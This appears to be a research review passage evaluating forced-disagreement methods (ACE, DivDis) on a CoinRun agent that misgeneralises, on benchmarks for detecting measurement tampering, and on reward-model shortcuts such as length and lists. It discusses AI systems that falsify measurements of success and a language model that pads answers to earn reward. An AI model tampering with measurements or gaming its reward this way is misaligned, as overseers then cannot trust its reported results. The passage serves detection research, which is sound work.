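Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an ordinary agent on 100,000 levels of this kind and then tested it with the coin in random places. In one test level it ran past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall. They then used ACE, the method that pushes two hypotheses apart on selected unlabelled inputs, as follows:

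1. Collect labelled examples from the training levels, some with a reward and some without. Each contains the last two images of the game and a mark for the agent's action.
2. Explore 50 levels in which the coin has moved, and record the first 50 steps without any reward information.
3. Use ACE on both sets of records to produce two candidate reward functions.
4. Show a person one image that each function scores highly, and keep the function whose image shows the intended success.
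5. Train the agent for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, with the chosen function as its reward.

One function rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin. The person's choice between two images supplied one bit of information. Armstrong and colleagues also trained a "prudent" agent on the average of the two functions, which didn't require the person to choose. They tested each agent on 50,000 levels.

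| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both functions | 65.42% |
| ACE, function chosen by a person | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than fourfold improvement because the ACE agent beat an agent that simply moves right by 16.2 points, while the ordinary agent beat it by 3.6. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues do not report results for an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, so it is unclear how many of these failures come from a poor reward function and how many from a lack of skill. The ACE agents also had extra practice in the new levels, unlike the ordinary agent. Practice alone probably does not explain the improvement, though, because the ACE agent turned back for a coin in the level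 where the ordinary agent stayed at the wall.

The prudent agent could do well because it could meet both goals by collecting the coin and then going right. Averaging would work less well for a language model whose candidate rewards were "be correct" and "be long", because the model would still earn more by padding a correct answer.

The paper calls ACE proprietary and gives no loss function for it. Other researchers therefore cannot repeat the most important step, in which 50 unlabelled levels yield two cleanly separated rewards. They also cannot check how much tuning this step took or whether the tuning relied on knowledge of the coin. Armstrong and colleagues also report only one figure for each agent, with no spread over training runs. Daniels and colleagues published a loss for ACE in 2025 but did not report CoinRun results, so it is uncertain whether the same loss produced the two CoinRun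 reward functions.

### Telling real successes from falsified ones

Daniels and colleagues did test ACE and DivDis on detecting measurement tampering, a problem closer to the oversight of language models. Developers often cannot observe directly whether a system achieved what they wanted, so they rely on measurements, which a capable system might falsify. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four text datasets for studying how to detect this (*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, 2023). They constructed the examples rather than training a system to tamper.

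Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements are always accurate, and an untrusted part, in which some apparent successes are fake. A detector must score real successes higher than fake ones without seeing the true outcomes of untrusted examples. The metric is AUC for separating real successes from fake ones, and random guessing gives 0.5.

In the trusted examples, "the measurements look good" and "the outcome is good" fit every label equally well, so standard training can produce a classifier that predicts the first instead of the second. On one dataset, a classifier trained on the trusted examples scored well below 0.5, meaning it usually ranked fake successes above real ones.

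Daniels and colleagues used two of the datasets. In one, the task is to tell whether an object is still in a list at the end of a short program. The other consists of stories in which an AI system has to make a certain profit. ACE and DivDis each trained two heads on the trusted labels and treated the untrusted examples as unlabelled.

A good outcome almost always comes with good measurements, so the two readings conflict only when the measurements look good and the outcome is bad. Daniels and colleagues therefore had ACE train its heads to disagree in only that direction. The head that learns to answer "no" on the disputed inputs is the one meant to follow the true outcome, so nobody has to label examples to identify it.

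The mix rate also suits ACE better than DivDis. In the untrusted training programs, about 40% are real successes and 10% are fake ones. The outcome is then good in 40% of cases and the measurements in 50%, and the two conflict in 10%. If they were independent, as DivDis's loss assumes, they would conflict in

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 50%

of cases. ACE's lower bound of 0.1 matches the true rate almost exactly.

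Averaged over eight runs, ACE and DivDis both beat the two simple baselines on both datasets. The baselines were a classifier trained on the trusted examples and a predictor of whether all the measurements would look good. ACE did better than DivDis, especially on the stories. The best detector, probing for evidence of tampering, had an AUC of 0.985 on the programs and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the programs but was further behind on the stories.

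Probing for evidence of tampering uses information that ACE and DivDis do not. Roger and colleagues train a small classifier to distinguish untrusted examples whose measurements contradict each other from trusted examples. Contradictory measurements suggest that something went wrong, and the classifier can then check for similar signs where all the measurements agree. About 15% of the untrusted training programs have contradictory measurements. The classifier would have nothing to learn from if there were only one measurement or if tampering always falsified every measurement.

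ACE could be useful in those situations, but the comparison did not test them. Roger and colleagues say that their other two datasets lack cases in which a failed attempt leaves strong evidence behind, and Daniels and colleagues used neither dataset. One of these datasets, on whether a program is correct, is the closest to a problem developers are likely to face soon. None of Roger and colleagues' techniques did much better than simple baselines on it. A result for ACE on that dataset would be more informative than its near tie on the programs in the comparison, where several methods already do well.

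The comparison also leaves out a method that would be a closer match for ACE. Roger and colleagues considered only examples whose measurements all look good and trained a classifier to tell the trusted from the untrusted, reasoning that fake successes look stranger than real ones. This method does not need contradictory measurements, and it beat the simple baselines on both datasets Daniels and colleagues used.

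### Has forced disagreement worked on reward models?

These experiments force disagreement only between classifiers and in one small environment, not between language reward models trained on preferences. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues trained ensembles of such reward models, but the members differed only in their random seeds. Armstrong and colleagues separated two reward functions, but in a simple game with clear labels for success. Daniels and colleagues used language models, but as classifiers of measured outcomes.

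Swapping the two answers in a preference pair also swaps the label, so if training uses both orders, the two kinds of conflict are equally common. ACE would then not need the adjustment that Daniels and colleagues made for unbalanced photographs and sentences. Unlabelled inputs would be easy to get, because the language model produces new answers throughout its training, including the long or list-filled ones that expose a flaw.

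Noisy labels would be a harder problem. ACE and DivDis look for hypotheses that all fit the labelled data, but Coste and colleagues report that human raters typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. A head that follows quality and a head that follows length would both contradict many labels, and a head that follows neither might fit about as well. The penalty for agreeing could then push a head toward one of these useless hypotheses.

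Length is also not perfectly correlated with preference, so the labels contain evidence against the shortcut. The lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found may be a better case for trying forced disagreement. Preferred and rejected answers contained lists equally often, so the labels gave little evidence about whether lists were good, and a reward model that favoured them could fit the data about as well as one that did not. If two heads disagree about lists, a few human comparisons of the trained model's answers could show which to keep.
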